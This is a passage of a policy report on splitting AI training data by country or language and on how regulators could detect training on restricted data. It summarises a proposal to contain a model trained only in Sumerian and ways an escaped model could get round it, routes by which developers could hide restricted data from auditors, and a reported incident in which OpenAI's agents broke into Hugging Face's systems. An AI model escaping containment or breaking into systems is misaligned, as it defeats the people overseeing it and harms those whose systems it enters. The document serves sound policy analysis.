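Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones varied widely during 2026. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported on a UK AI Security Institute study that put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That estimate concerns cybersecurity tasks and may not apply to other work.

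Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an even smaller gap in October. Bloomberg Intelligence had compared scores on LiveBench, a general test, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. However, models with similar high scores can still differ greatly on harder work, and a 3% gap doesn't show how many months it would take to close.

By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that the gap might grow to nine months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse, so part of the difference in scores comes from that change. The article also cites Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between two slightly older models,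 GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Together, these estimates put China's best models roughly four to nine months behind. Industry leaders and analysts attribute the gap mostly to computing power. At a conference in Beijing in January, executives named limited computing power and US controls on advanced chips as their main obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. They said American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger. Tom's Hardware blames tighter rules on renting chips in other Asian countries and American companies' efforts to prevent distillation.

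The firewall was in place all year, both when the estimates showed the gap narrowing and when they showed it widening, so it is a poor explanation for the changes, though it could still be a constant handicap. Chinese developers have to pay for extra filtering and legal checks, and nobody has trained the same model with and without China's restrictions to measure their effect. The barriers probably hold Chinese laboratories back somewhat, but much less than the shortage of chips does.

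Pretraining, the stage that uses general web text, also takes a smaller share of computing power than it used to. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis that its share at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%. Total computing power grew enormously, so the smaller share does not mean that pretraining has become unimportant. But the shift suggests that a firewall around web pages would leave much of today's AI development unaffected.

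The Chinese case is weak evidence about what a strict division of training data would do, because China did not impose one. Its government tried to control what citizens read while helping its companies compete. A government that wanted to slow its own laboratories would also have to block archives, foreign servers and data purchases, and inspect the laboratories' training data.

### Estimates of lost trade and output

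The OECD/WTO study estimates that if every country allowed data to leave only after case-by-case approval, a scenario it calls "data autarky", world output would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%.

The researchers first compared countries' exports with how strictly each country restricts digital trade. They used a gravity model, a standard statistical method for explaining trade between pairs of countries. They estimated that case-by-case approval raises the cost of exporting some business services by about 23%, telecommunications by 16% and computer equipment by less than 2%.

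To find out how much customers value safeguards on their data, they also surveyed businesses online in May and June 2022, asking how different rules would affect costs and sales. Finally, they put the results into a model of the world economy that calculates how prices, production and trade adjust when costs and demand change.

| What all countries do | World output | World exports |
|---|---|---|
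| Allow data to leave only after case-by-case approval | −4.53% | −8.45% |
| Require such approval only for transfers to a rival geopolitical bloc | −0.94% | −1.76% |
| Remove all rules on data flows | −0.91% | −2.12% |
| Replace missing or very strict rules with moderate safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% |
| Require local storage and ban transfers in finance, telecoms and computer services | −0.56% | −0.95% |
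| Require local storage and ban transfers in every industry | −4.63% | −8.49% |

The losses come almost entirely from stopping data from crossing borders. Requiring companies to keep a local copy, without limiting transfers, changes world output by less than 0.1%.

These figures are much less certain than their decimal places make them look. Only 85 businesses completed the survey, and about a third of them said they didn't know what the rules would cost or how much they would add to sales. The economic data is from 2017. The study describes its scenarios as hypothetical and not intended to measure the cost of existing rules precisely. It is more useful for comparing policies, and its finding that a total division costs several times as much as one between rival blocs is probably more reliable than either figure.

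Sun and Trefler (2023) studied AI more directly, by examining individual mobile apps. They found that adding AI increased an app's foreign users about tenfold on average. The effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows, according to the summary in the OECD/WTO study. Companies in these countries may therefore be cut off from useful foreign software even if nobody has banned it. But the apps date from 2015 to 2020, mostly before people used chatbots, and these countries may also deter foreign apps in other ways.

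### Why these figures do not apply to AI training

None of these estimates measures the cost of a restriction confined to AI training. Most of the losses in the OECD/WTO model come from disruption to ordinary business, such as a hotel chain sending bookings between countries or a manufacturer sharing designs with its suppliers. A rule that barred developers from training on foreign data could still allow these transfers, so 4.5% of world output would be far too high an estimate of its direct cost.

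The model also omits costs that a training restriction would have. It does not link the data a developer trains on to the quality of the resulting AI system, or that quality to the productivity of its users. If separate national corpora made medical AI less accurate, for example, the model would not include the harm to patients. It also omits any benefit from a lower risk of dangerous AI, which would be the purpose of the restriction.

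Sun and Trefler's result has a similar limitation. It concerns how many people use an AI product abroad, while a training restriction would affect how the developer builds the product.

It might be hard to confine a restriction to training. In the OECD/WTO survey, 70% of businesses said it would be costly to separate their data by type or by country of origin. A company that could not easily tell which records its partners might use for training might stop sending any of them. The cost of the rule could then rise toward that of a general restriction, though it would still be well below that of data autarky.

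### The case for national control

Privacy is the strongest reason for national rules on training data. People who posted family photos in 2012 did not agree to help build a commercial chatbot, and without regulators many would have had no practical way to object. The European and Brazilian cases show that regulators can win people notice, time and a usable way to refuse. Regulators won these concessions with a pause of weeks or months, without permanently banning training or requiring the data to stay within their borders.

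The OECD/WTO results also support some regulation. In the model, world output falls if every country abolishes its data rules, because customers trust foreign companies less and buy less from them. High-income countries lose the most, about 1.5% of output. The estimated size of this effect depends on the small survey, but the reasoning is sound, since people are more willing to send medical or financial records abroad if the law still protects those records there.

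National rules also give governments bargaining power over very large companies. APNIC Labs describes an internet dominated by five American companies, partly because a company with more users collects more data, improves its service and attracts still more users. Brazil can negotiate with Meta in a way that a single user can't. But countries tend to write their own versions of the rules. The largest companies can afford to comply with all of them, while a small competitor may have to stay out of some countries, which strengthens the companies the rules were meant to restrain.

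Some governments want local control so that their own industries, rather than foreign ones, profit from their citizens' data. The OECD/WTO study suggests that poorer countries would usually lose from this, because restrictions raise their trading costs without winning them much trust. It projects that low-income countries would gain about 5% of output if all countries moved to moderate safeguards. The study notes, however, that its model leaves out the advantages of scale that might let a protected industry grow until it could compete. China's large technology companies are the obvious example, though few countries have a home market big enough to copy China.

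For AI governance, the most useful power in these cases may be the ability to demand information. The Irish regulator made Meta document its risks and report on its safeguards as a condition of going ahead. A government could similarly require tests for dangerous abilities without dividing any data, as long as the developer wants something the government can refuse, such as access to customers in its country.

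## Dividing data along language lines

Training data could be divided by language instead of by country. Developers could train each model on text in a single language, so that no model learned from everything people have written. Alternatively, people could keep certain knowledge only in languages that developers leave out of training. Nobody seems to have developed either idea into a proposal for governing AI.

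### The closest existing idea

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, comes closest to proposing a division of training data by language. A developer would translate a large scientific corpus into Sumerian, a language that died out about 4,000 years ago, and train a powerful "scientist" model only on that. A weaker model, the "reporter", would translate the scientist's answers into English, but only if they were about an approved subject such as medical research. The scientist could not manipulate people by speaking to them directly. If it escaped, any Sumerian it posted online would look suspicious.

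The essay's proposal is meant to contain a model without withholding knowledge from it, since the scientist would still learn all the science in the corpus. The essay presents the idea as food for thought and reports that about two hours went into researching Sumerian.

Readers of the essay objected that Sumerian has no words for modern drugs, and that a model would be harder to monitor if it reasoned in a language people can't read. They argued that an escaped model could use translation software or learn English by collecting examples. It could also write computer code and mathematics, which look much the same in every country.

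The last objection applies to any division by language. Virus genomes and laboratory measurements aren't written in a human language either, so a language rule would not cover the biological data that worries governments most.

### How much text each language has

Estimates of each language's share of the web depend on what the researchers count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *WWW state of multilingualism* counts web pages instead and puts English at 20.08%, Chinese at 19.04%, Hindi at 3.77% and German at 2.15%.

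Counts of cleaned training text are more useful here. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) counts the words in a public corpus of 193 languages and language varieties. The last two columns of the table scale these counts so that the English corpus has 10 trillion tokens. The scaling assumes that all the languages have the same number of tokens per word and uses the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

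| Language | Words in the corpus | Size relative to English | Tokens available | Suitable model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,862 billion | 1 | 10 trillion | 500 billion parameters |
| German | 252 billion | 1/11 | 880 billion | 44 billion parameters |
| Hindi | 8.6 billion | 1/331 | 30 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Swahili | 0.72 billion | 1/3,988 | 2.5 billion | 125 million parameters |

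A German-only developer would be in about the same position as the developer in the earlier scaling example that lost nine tenths of its text. A Swahili-only developer would have enough text for a model about as big as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Repeating the text could not make up the difference, because even under the optimistic formula, unlimited passes over the Hindi text would be equivalent to only about 500 billion fresh tokens, and over the Swahili text to about 41 billion.

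Restricting a developer to English data would do it very little harm. A newer version of the corpus, described in *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), has 16 trillion tokens of English and 13 trillion in all other languages combined. Under the re-estimated scaling formula, cutting a 10-trillion-token corpus to its English share raises the loss by only about 0.009. A language rule would therefore hardly slow American companies, but it would severely handicap developers who had to work in almost any other language.

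The exact ratios are uncertain. *FineWeb2* (2025), another public corpus, contains a similar amount of German, 262 billion words. But EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that the matching English corpus has about 11.5 trillion words, which would mean about 44 times as much English as German. Burchell and colleagues say that their software favours European languages, at least when it matches translated sentences, so they may have missed some Hindi and Swahili text.

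Small corpora also often cover a narrow range of subjects. Oepen and colleagues found that biblical websites supplied more than half of the documents in up to 25 of their smaller datasets, especially those in African languages. A model trained on one of these datasets alone would learn far more about the Bible than about practical subjects such as medicine.

Even projects that put a national language first use other data too. Common Crawl describes the GPT-NL corpus as the largest permissively licensed collection of Dutch, with 36 billion Dutch tokens. The corpus also includes English, computer code, German and Danish.

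### Machine translation

Translation is the easiest way around a language rule. Oepen and colleagues took a sample of about 28 billion tokens from an English corpus of educational web pages and used fairly small models to translate it into 36 languages and language variants. This produced about 1 trillion tokens, or roughly 28 billion per language. For Basque, one of the 36, they had collected only 3.2 billion tokens from the web, so the translated sample provides almost nine times as much text. Translating a second English sample produced another 2.3 trillion tokens.

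Small models trained on these translations gave encouraging results, though Oepen and colleagues want larger tests before developers rely on them. Dataconomy's *Is your native language actually an AI safety blind spot* (2025) reports that the project behind Aya, a family of multilingual models, similarly found that for rare languages, the extra data from translation matters more than the loss of quality.

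A government could declare that translated text counts as text in its original language. Inspectors would then have to recognise good translations among billions of documents. The government would also need a policy on translation software, which has to learn from at least two languages. Exempting that software would preserve the main way around the language restriction, and a ban would come too late to contain the open-weight translation models already in circulation.

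Keeping dangerous knowledge in a language excluded from training data is even less promising. If a laboratory published a hazardous method only in Icelandic, for example, anyone who found the paper could translate it in seconds and paste the translation into a prompt. Encrypting the paper or keeping it in a secure facility would protect it much better, and the scientists would not have to write in another language.

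### Transfer between languages

Cross-lingual transfer happens when a model uses in one language what it learned in another. For example, a model may learn about a chemical reaction only from Russian text and later explain it in English. A perfectly enforced one-language rule would prevent this, because a model trained only on English would never see any Russian.

Perfect enforcement is unlikely, because even a tiny share of a large corpus can contain a lot of foreign text. Fluent speakers who checked samples of the corpus that Oepen and colleagues built estimated that 0% to 1% of its English documents were in another language. If the true figure were 0.3%, a 10-trillion-token English corpus would contain about 30 billion foreign tokens, as many as the entire Hindi corpus in the table. Burchell and colleagues note that models trained on supposedly English data have shown impressive abilities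 in other languages.

*ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps or hurts a model in another, for every pairing of 38 languages. It also studied the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse at each one because its capacity is limited. The paper gives a formula for how much larger the model and its corpus must be to add languages without losing performance. A company with plenty of chips can therefore train a model large enough to handle the extra languages, so the curse gives the largest developers little reason to limit themselves to one.

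Oepen and colleagues trained a separate small model for each of 57 languages. These models averaged 93.5% on grammar tests, compared with 91.4% for a much larger multilingual model. However, the small models had newer and probably cleaner training data, and recognising a grammatical sentence takes much less knowledge of the world than answering a medical question.

### Removing knowledge in one language

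Researchers have also tested whether knowledge removed from a model in one language survives in others. They use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen material. This tests a language rule only indirectly, because the model has already learned the material, but it helps show whether a model stores knowledge separately for each language.

In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), researchers taught a model the same material in five languages, then tried to make the model forget it using only the English version. In one set of runs, the share of exact matches fell to between 0.87 and 0.92 in English but stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. The model forgot little even in English, so this was a mild test.

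*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) looked for facts that a model could no longer produce in one language but could still produce in another. Languages held out of the training had persistence scores between 0.05 and 0.20, where 0 means that nothing survived.

Studies disagree about how far forgetting spreads between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that it stays mostly in the language where researchers apply it, with some spread between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that it often spreads at least partly, and more reliably when researchers apply it in several languages together. It concludes that a model stores facts mainly in a form shared across its languages.

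These results may be compatible if models store facts in a form shared across languages but retrieve them in partly separate ways for each language. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. A model processes text through a series of layers, and changing the layers where its languages converge affected all the languages. Changing the last layers, which mainly choose the words of a particular language, had almost no effect. After this change, an internal measure of how well the model recalled the English material went from 29.39% to 29.42%.

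Much of the apparent forgetting may also be superficial. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) restored "forgotten" knowledge in several languages by adjusting the model's internal activity without showing it the material again, so the knowledge was still in the model.

These experiments suggest that filtering only English text may not keep a dangerous subject out of a multilingual model. A filter that recognised hazardous papers only in English would leave the Russian and Chinese versions in the corpus, and the model could probably use some of what it learned from them to answer in English. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes earlier findings on forgetting across languages as incomplete, uneven and asymmetric, so a developer could not use one pair of languages to predict how much knowledge would carry over between others, and would have to test many pairs.

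### Censorship and state propaganda in training data

Supporters of separate corpora could argue that variety protects against shared mistakes. If every model learns from the same web pages, they may all repeat the same false claim, whereas models trained on different sources could be checked against each other. But text from separate communities also differs because governments differ in what they allow people to publish.

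Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two Chinese-language encyclopedias. They trained one set of word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it, on Chinese Wikipedia and another on Baidu Baike, which is subject to Chinese censorship. "Democracy" was closer to positive words such as "stability" in the Wikipedia embeddings and closer to words such as "chaos" in the Baidu embeddings. The researchers then used each set of embeddings to build a program that rated news headlines. The two programs rated headlines about elections and surveillance differently, even though both had learned from the same labelled examples.

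Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated media in public training datasets. When they gave an open-weight model extra training on such material, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The extra-training experiment is the strongest evidence here, because it separates the effect of propaganda from other differences between Chinese and English writing.

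In both studies, the bias comes from control over what people publish, not from the language itself. Limiting a model to one language would make this bias worse by removing text in other languages that might contradict the official account. If the language is used mainly in one authoritarian country, the model would have few independent sources on that country's politics. A model limited to Spanish or Arabic would be less vulnerable, because many governments and exile communities publish in those languages.

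The benefit of variety seems much smaller. Two isolated models can reveal each other's mistakes only if someone translates and compares their answers. Developers could also get variety by training models on different mixes of sources and languages, without restricting any model to one language.

### Costs to speakers of small languages

Speakers of languages with little digital text would lose the most. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* notes that Swahili has 200 million speakers but too little digital text for AI models to learn from, while Welsh has fewer speakers but is better documented. Burchell and colleagues' corpus contains 718 million words of Swahili and 409 million of Welsh. This amounts to under four words per Swahili speaker, compared with about 760 for each of the roughly 538,000 people who said they spoke Welsh in Wales's 2021 census.

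*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) reports that models are already less capable and less safe in many languages outside a small dominant group. Multilingual training can help by letting a model apply what it learned from larger languages to smaller ones. *Apertus*, the open Swiss model, was trained on web text in 1,811 languages and on paired translations. A one-language rule would forbid models like it and leave most of those languages with a very weak model or none.

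Translation would suffer directly, because translation systems learn from matching sentences in two languages. Bad translation can already do serious harm. The World Economic Forum (2024) relays one US translator's account that inaccurate translation apps had derailed four in ten of the translator's Afghan asylum cases in 2023. Asylum translators reported mistakes that included software turning names into months. Human translators could do the work instead, if applicants could find and afford them.

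Some communities want to restrict data in their own language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a language database with elders and other speakers. To keep the database under the community's control, it wrote a licence that lets speakers decide who may use their recordings and for whose benefit. Thorbecke, a columnist who covers technology in Asia, considers community involvement essential to collecting this data accurately and without exploitation. A rule limiting each model to one language would take away the speakers' control over how their recordings are used, even if they wanted a model that could translate between Māori and English.

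Science would also lose some of its ability to share findings across borders. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, found that more than a third of the documents on biodiversity conservation published in 2014 were not in English. They also note that in 2004 the World Health Organization at first missed reports of bird flu in Chinese pigs because the reports had appeared in Chinese-language journals. A model that reads both Chinese and English could help health officials find such reports sooner.

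## How anyone could tell that restricted data was used

A rule against training on certain data has little force if nobody can tell when a developer breaks it. Breaches are hard to spot because a finished model is a long list of numbers, with no index of the documents it was trained on. An investigator has to infer the training data from the model's behaviour or get the developer to open its records. Inference needs less cooperation from the developer, but on the current evidence the records are much more reliable.

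### Canary markers

A canary marker, or canary token, is a unique string, often a long random code, included in documents that should be kept out of training. Developers can search their corpus for the string and drop every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large set of test questions for language models, carries one so that developers can avoid training on the answers. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this method depends on developers' goodwill.

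Hausenloy and colleagues propose making the search compulsory. Owners of hazardous documents would register the markers in them with a regulator, which would privately tell developers what to look for. If the list of markers leaked, anyone who had it could use it to find the documents.

A marker can also expose a developer who used the document anyway, if the model repeats the marker. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes a 28-character marker and searches a model's answers for it in two ways. The first search looks for an exact match, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. The second compares each 28-character stretch of the answer with the marker and counts how many characters would have to change for the two to match, which catches imperfect copies.

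The project put the same marker in its public repository and on a private set of questions, so a match usually means only that the developer crawled the public copy. A match suggests that the private questions leaked if the developer never had the public ones, but it is hard to establish that the developer didn't have them. Using separate markers for the public and private material would avoid this confusion, and giving each approved user a copy with a different marker could show who leaked a restricted dataset.

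Models don't easily memorize a random string. According to *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), data owners have to repeat the string exactly across many documents, and post-training can weaken the model's memory of it. The paper proposes planting invented facts instead, which last better. But invented facts in an archive of pathogen data could mislead the scientists who use it.

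A data owner can also hide a statistical pattern in a document's wording. In simplified form, a secret key marks some of the possible next words at each point, and a program rewrites the document to favour them. A model trained on the rewritten document may learn to slightly favour the marked words too, which the owner can measure in its answers. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses such a pattern to detect training without seeing the model's internal probabilities. The method suits prose much better than genomes or laboratory measurements, because rewriting those would change the data.

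Error rates for markers are poorly known. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports detection rates of 33% to 78%, with false alarms on 5% of clean models, but these rates come from a simulation, not from trained models. Weinberg assumed how strongly a model would react to marked text, and the rates mostly reflect that assumption.

### Membership tests

A membership test checks whether a model trained on a given passage, and it needs no marker. The investigator gives the model the passage and records the probability it assigns to each token. Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar new text, so unusually high probabilities suggest that the passage was in the corpus. The test produces a score, and the investigator chooses how high it must be to flag the passage.

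Some passages, such as standard legal notices, are easy for a model to predict whether or not it has seen them. The most thorough way to account for this is to train many reference models, some with the passage and some without, and see which group the suspect model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) did this with 128 reference models per test, for models of up to a billion parameters.

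Even so, under normal training conditions the test scored a training text above an outside text less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 1,000 texts it flagged most strongly for one model, 713 were training data. Chance would have given about 500, because the model had trained on half of the candidates. Data is easier to detect when a model trains on it repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the success rate rose from 57% after one pass to 80% after ten.

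In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test for pretraining data without the extra computation that reference models require. They split each document into chunks, combine several measures of the model's confidence, and give extra weight to the few chunks that show the strongest signs of training. For fine-tuning data, they compare the model with the version the developer started from.

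| Training material | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, used in pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic articles, ten passes of fine-tuning | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers, two passes of fine-tuning | 53.5% | 82.1% |

These rates are for single documents in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They suggest that a developer who fine-tunes on a small forbidden dataset runs a real risk of being caught, while one who mixes the same data into a huge pretraining corpus probably does not.

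To run the tests, the investigator also needs the model's token probabilities, some documents whose use or non-use is already known, and others that the developer certainly did not use. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer could help identify the known examples, but a developer that is hiding something is unlikely to help.

### Differences in date and topic

Many published membership tests may have detected a text's age rather than whether the model trained on it. To check a test, researchers need some texts that the model trained on and some that it didn't. They have often used older documents for the first group and newer documents for the second, so a test can succeed by distinguishing old text from new.

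In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that tried to identify training texts without looking at an AI model. One common dataset, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which are the supposed training texts, and pages from 2023 onwards. A classifier that saw only the words on each page caught 94.7% of the supposed training texts with a 5% false alarm rate, while the best published membership test caught 43.2%. Similar classifiers beat the best published results on all eight datasets that the team examined.

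Choosing texts close together in time helps less than expected. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain certain telltale terms, such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked newer datasets of text and images and found severe differences in most of them.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) takes the criticism further. It argues that nobody can measure the false-alarm rate of any membership test without a fair sample of texts that the developer could have used but didn't. This seems right, and it is a serious problem in court, where the accused developer will ask for that rate.

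The objection mostly doesn't apply to the table's result for scientific papers, because both groups of papers came from the Pile, a public corpus whose creators had set some documents aside before anyone trained on it. Niu and colleagues also tested books, which they sorted by publication date, but Das and colleagues had already warned that this book collection probably had the usual flaw.

The holder of a restricted dataset can withhold a random tenth of the records in advance as a fair comparison sample. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the released records than to the withheld ones, date and topic can't explain the difference. An owner who has to publish everything can instead write several versions of each document and release only one. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses watermarked rephrasings in a test that limits false detections, and tries it on paper abstracts and blog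 articles.

### Tests of whole datasets

A regulator usually wants to know whether a developer used a dataset, and doesn't need to know about each document in it. The question about the dataset is easier to answer because weak evidence from many documents can be added up. Niu and colleagues' test could identify fewer than a tenth of the individual papers that the model had trained on. But when half of the papers in a sample came from the training corpus, the test flagged about 75% of samples of 30 papers and every sample of 100.

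Detection gets much harder when the developer used only a small part of the dataset. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of documents an investigator must test to have an 80% chance of detection with 5% false alarms:

n ≈ (2.49 / (s × d))²

Here s is the share of the tested documents that the developer used, and d is the gap between the average scores of used and unused documents, measured in standard deviations. If d is 0.5, the investigator needs about 25 documents when the developer used all of them, about 2,500 when it used a tenth, and about 250,000 when it used a hundredth. Many specialised datasets contain fewer than 250,000 documents.

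The formula is only a guide, and it failed in the researchers' own trials at the small sample sizes it recommended. But it shows why a finding of "no evidence" can mean very little. A test of 100 documents would almost certainly miss a developer that had used one in a hundred of the restricted documents.

Existing tests of whole datasets also make many mistakes outside the laboratory. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three leading tests to 25 models, and the results were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One test mistook differences between two sets of documents for signs of training. Another usually failed to detect training when it had only a few thousand documents. In one experiment, the third flagged every set of documents from the Pile as training data, including those the models had never seen. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude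 that statistical tests can't yet replace records of where the data came from.

### False alarms among many models

Even a much better test would produce mostly false alarms if a regulator used it to search for rare offenders. Suppose developers trained 10 of 1,000 models on a forbidden dataset. A test that catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 8 models correctly and about 50 wrongly.

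| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the dataset | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Did not use it | 990 | about 50 | about 940 |

The regulator gets about 58 alarms, and only 8 are real, so a developer whose model sets off the alarm has roughly a one in seven chance of being guilty. The error rates here are nearly the same as in the medical experiment, the most successful in the earlier table, although those were for single records, not whole models.

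A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. If the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, a regulator who tested one scientific paper per model would get one or two real alarms and about ten false ones. About the same share of alarms would be real as before, and eight or nine offenders would go undetected.

A second test with the same error rates would narrow the 58 flagged models to about six real alarms and two or three false ones, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But two membership tests may well make the same errors, since a dataset that differs in date or topic can cause errors in both.

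Testing makes more sense when a developer is already under suspicion, for example because a whistleblower has come forward or a vendor has found an odd purchase while checking its customers. If half of 20 suspected models had used the dataset, the test would give 8 real alarms and, on average, less than one false alarm.

### Proof of training data

A developer could also use a proof-of-training-data scheme, in which it declares its corpus and gives evidence that training on it produced the model. Hausenloy and colleagues describe this as an emerging mechanism that could help regulators check whether a model was trained on prohibited data.

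One way to check what data a developer used is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records a fingerprint of each batch of data, a short code that changes if the data does. An auditor picks a stretch of the run, loads the copy saved at its start, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two differ too much, the developer probably used other data.

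An auditor can realistically repeat only part of a large training run. If the run is divided into 1,000 equal stretches, repeating 10 of them at random takes about 1% of the original computation. If the developer used forbidden data in 100 stretches, the auditor has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer used all of it in one stretch, the chance is 1%.

Even a direct check might miss small amounts of forbidden data. AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the auditor has to accept small differences, and a few extra documents might change the model no more than that. Hausenloy and colleagues give no error rates or costs for these schemes, and nobody seems to have shown one working on the largest training runs.

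A successful proof also covers only the model the developer declares. It doesn't rule out a second model trained in secret, and someone still has to check the declared corpus for forbidden material.

### Dataset reports and current law

Hausenloy and colleagues want large developers to report, through a secure government platform, the sources, size and composition of their datasets, how they filtered them, and any important changes. A dishonest developer can leave a dataset out, so a report is useful mainly if an auditor can compare it with other evidence or if the penalty for lying is severe.

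The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a much less detailed version, a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could begin enforcing it in August 2026. Its template asks developers to name large public datasets and the biggest tenth of the web domains they crawled, but asks for far less about data they licensed privately.

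Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. As of late 2026, it is unclear how fully developers have complied with the European and Californian duties.

Full compliance would help copyright holders more than it would help a regulator looking for dangerous data. A list of the biggest websites won't reveal a small collection of virus measurements, and nobody routinely checks the summaries against the corpus. California's separate law on the most advanced models, SB 53, doesn't solve these problems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says the law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic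 risk.

### Paraphrased, translated and synthetic copies

A developer who expects an inspection can have another model rewrite the restricted documents and then train on the rewritten versions, which keep the facts but no longer match the original text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that such rewriting makes it unclear what it means for a document to be in the training data.

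Rewriting a text removes any canary string and probably weakens a pattern hidden in the choice of words. It also weakens membership tests, which measure a model's confidence in the original wording. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on test questions in several forms and found that exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then by copies with the words shuffled. Translation should hide the source even better, because it keeps hardly any of the original tokens.

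Synthetic data can further obscure the use of a restricted dataset. A developer could train one model on the dataset, ask it thousands of questions, delete the model, and train a second one on the answers. A proof of training data for the second model would be accurate, and a dataset report could truthfully list the answers as synthetic. An auditor would find the breach only by asking where the synthetic data came from.

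Testing what a model knows, rather than which words it has seen, avoids part of this problem. If a model can accurately give hundreds of unpublished measurements that nobody could deduce, some version of the data very likely reached it, whatever the wording. This works only for facts that are available nowhere else. For a published virus genome, the model could have learned the same facts from a textbook or another database.

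### What auditors would need, and what it would cost

To catch a careful offender, auditors would need to see much more than the model's answers:

- A searchable copy of the full corpus, including data for post-training, would let them look for forbidden material and rewritten versions of it.
- For synthetic data, they would need the name of the model that wrote it, the prompts, and any documents that the prompts contained.
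- Contracts, payments and download logs could reveal datasets that the developer left out of its report.
- Saved copies of the model and records of computer use would help them check the declared training run and look for undeclared ones.

Investigators who can't see the training corpus can save a lot of work if they have access to the model's token probabilities. One experiment in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) examined a model whose training on test questions had been disguised. Tests that used token probabilities gave clear results with 50 to 100 questions, while tests that used only the model's answers needed about 200 to 1,000.

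Outside investigators currently get far less than this, even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

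A developer might also give auditors misleading answers, for example by returning the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models and found that access to a model's internal calculations mattered most for detecting such answers. More queries and computing power could make up for limited access in some other kinds of audit, such as tests for unfair treatment of different groups.

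The amount of computing needed depends heavily on the method. Searching a corpus for canary strings takes little, and Niu and colleagues' test only has to run each document through the finished model. Hayes and colleagues' method would require an investigator to train 128 models comparable to the suspect one, which is infeasible for the largest models. Proof of training data requires a lot of storage as well as repeated training. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so 1,000 copies take up about a petabyte, and restarting the training from any of them requires several times as much data again.

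Governments may find it harder to get qualified staff than computers. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that governments would have to build the expertise to assess large, complicated reports. People with that expertise can usually earn more at the companies they would inspect.

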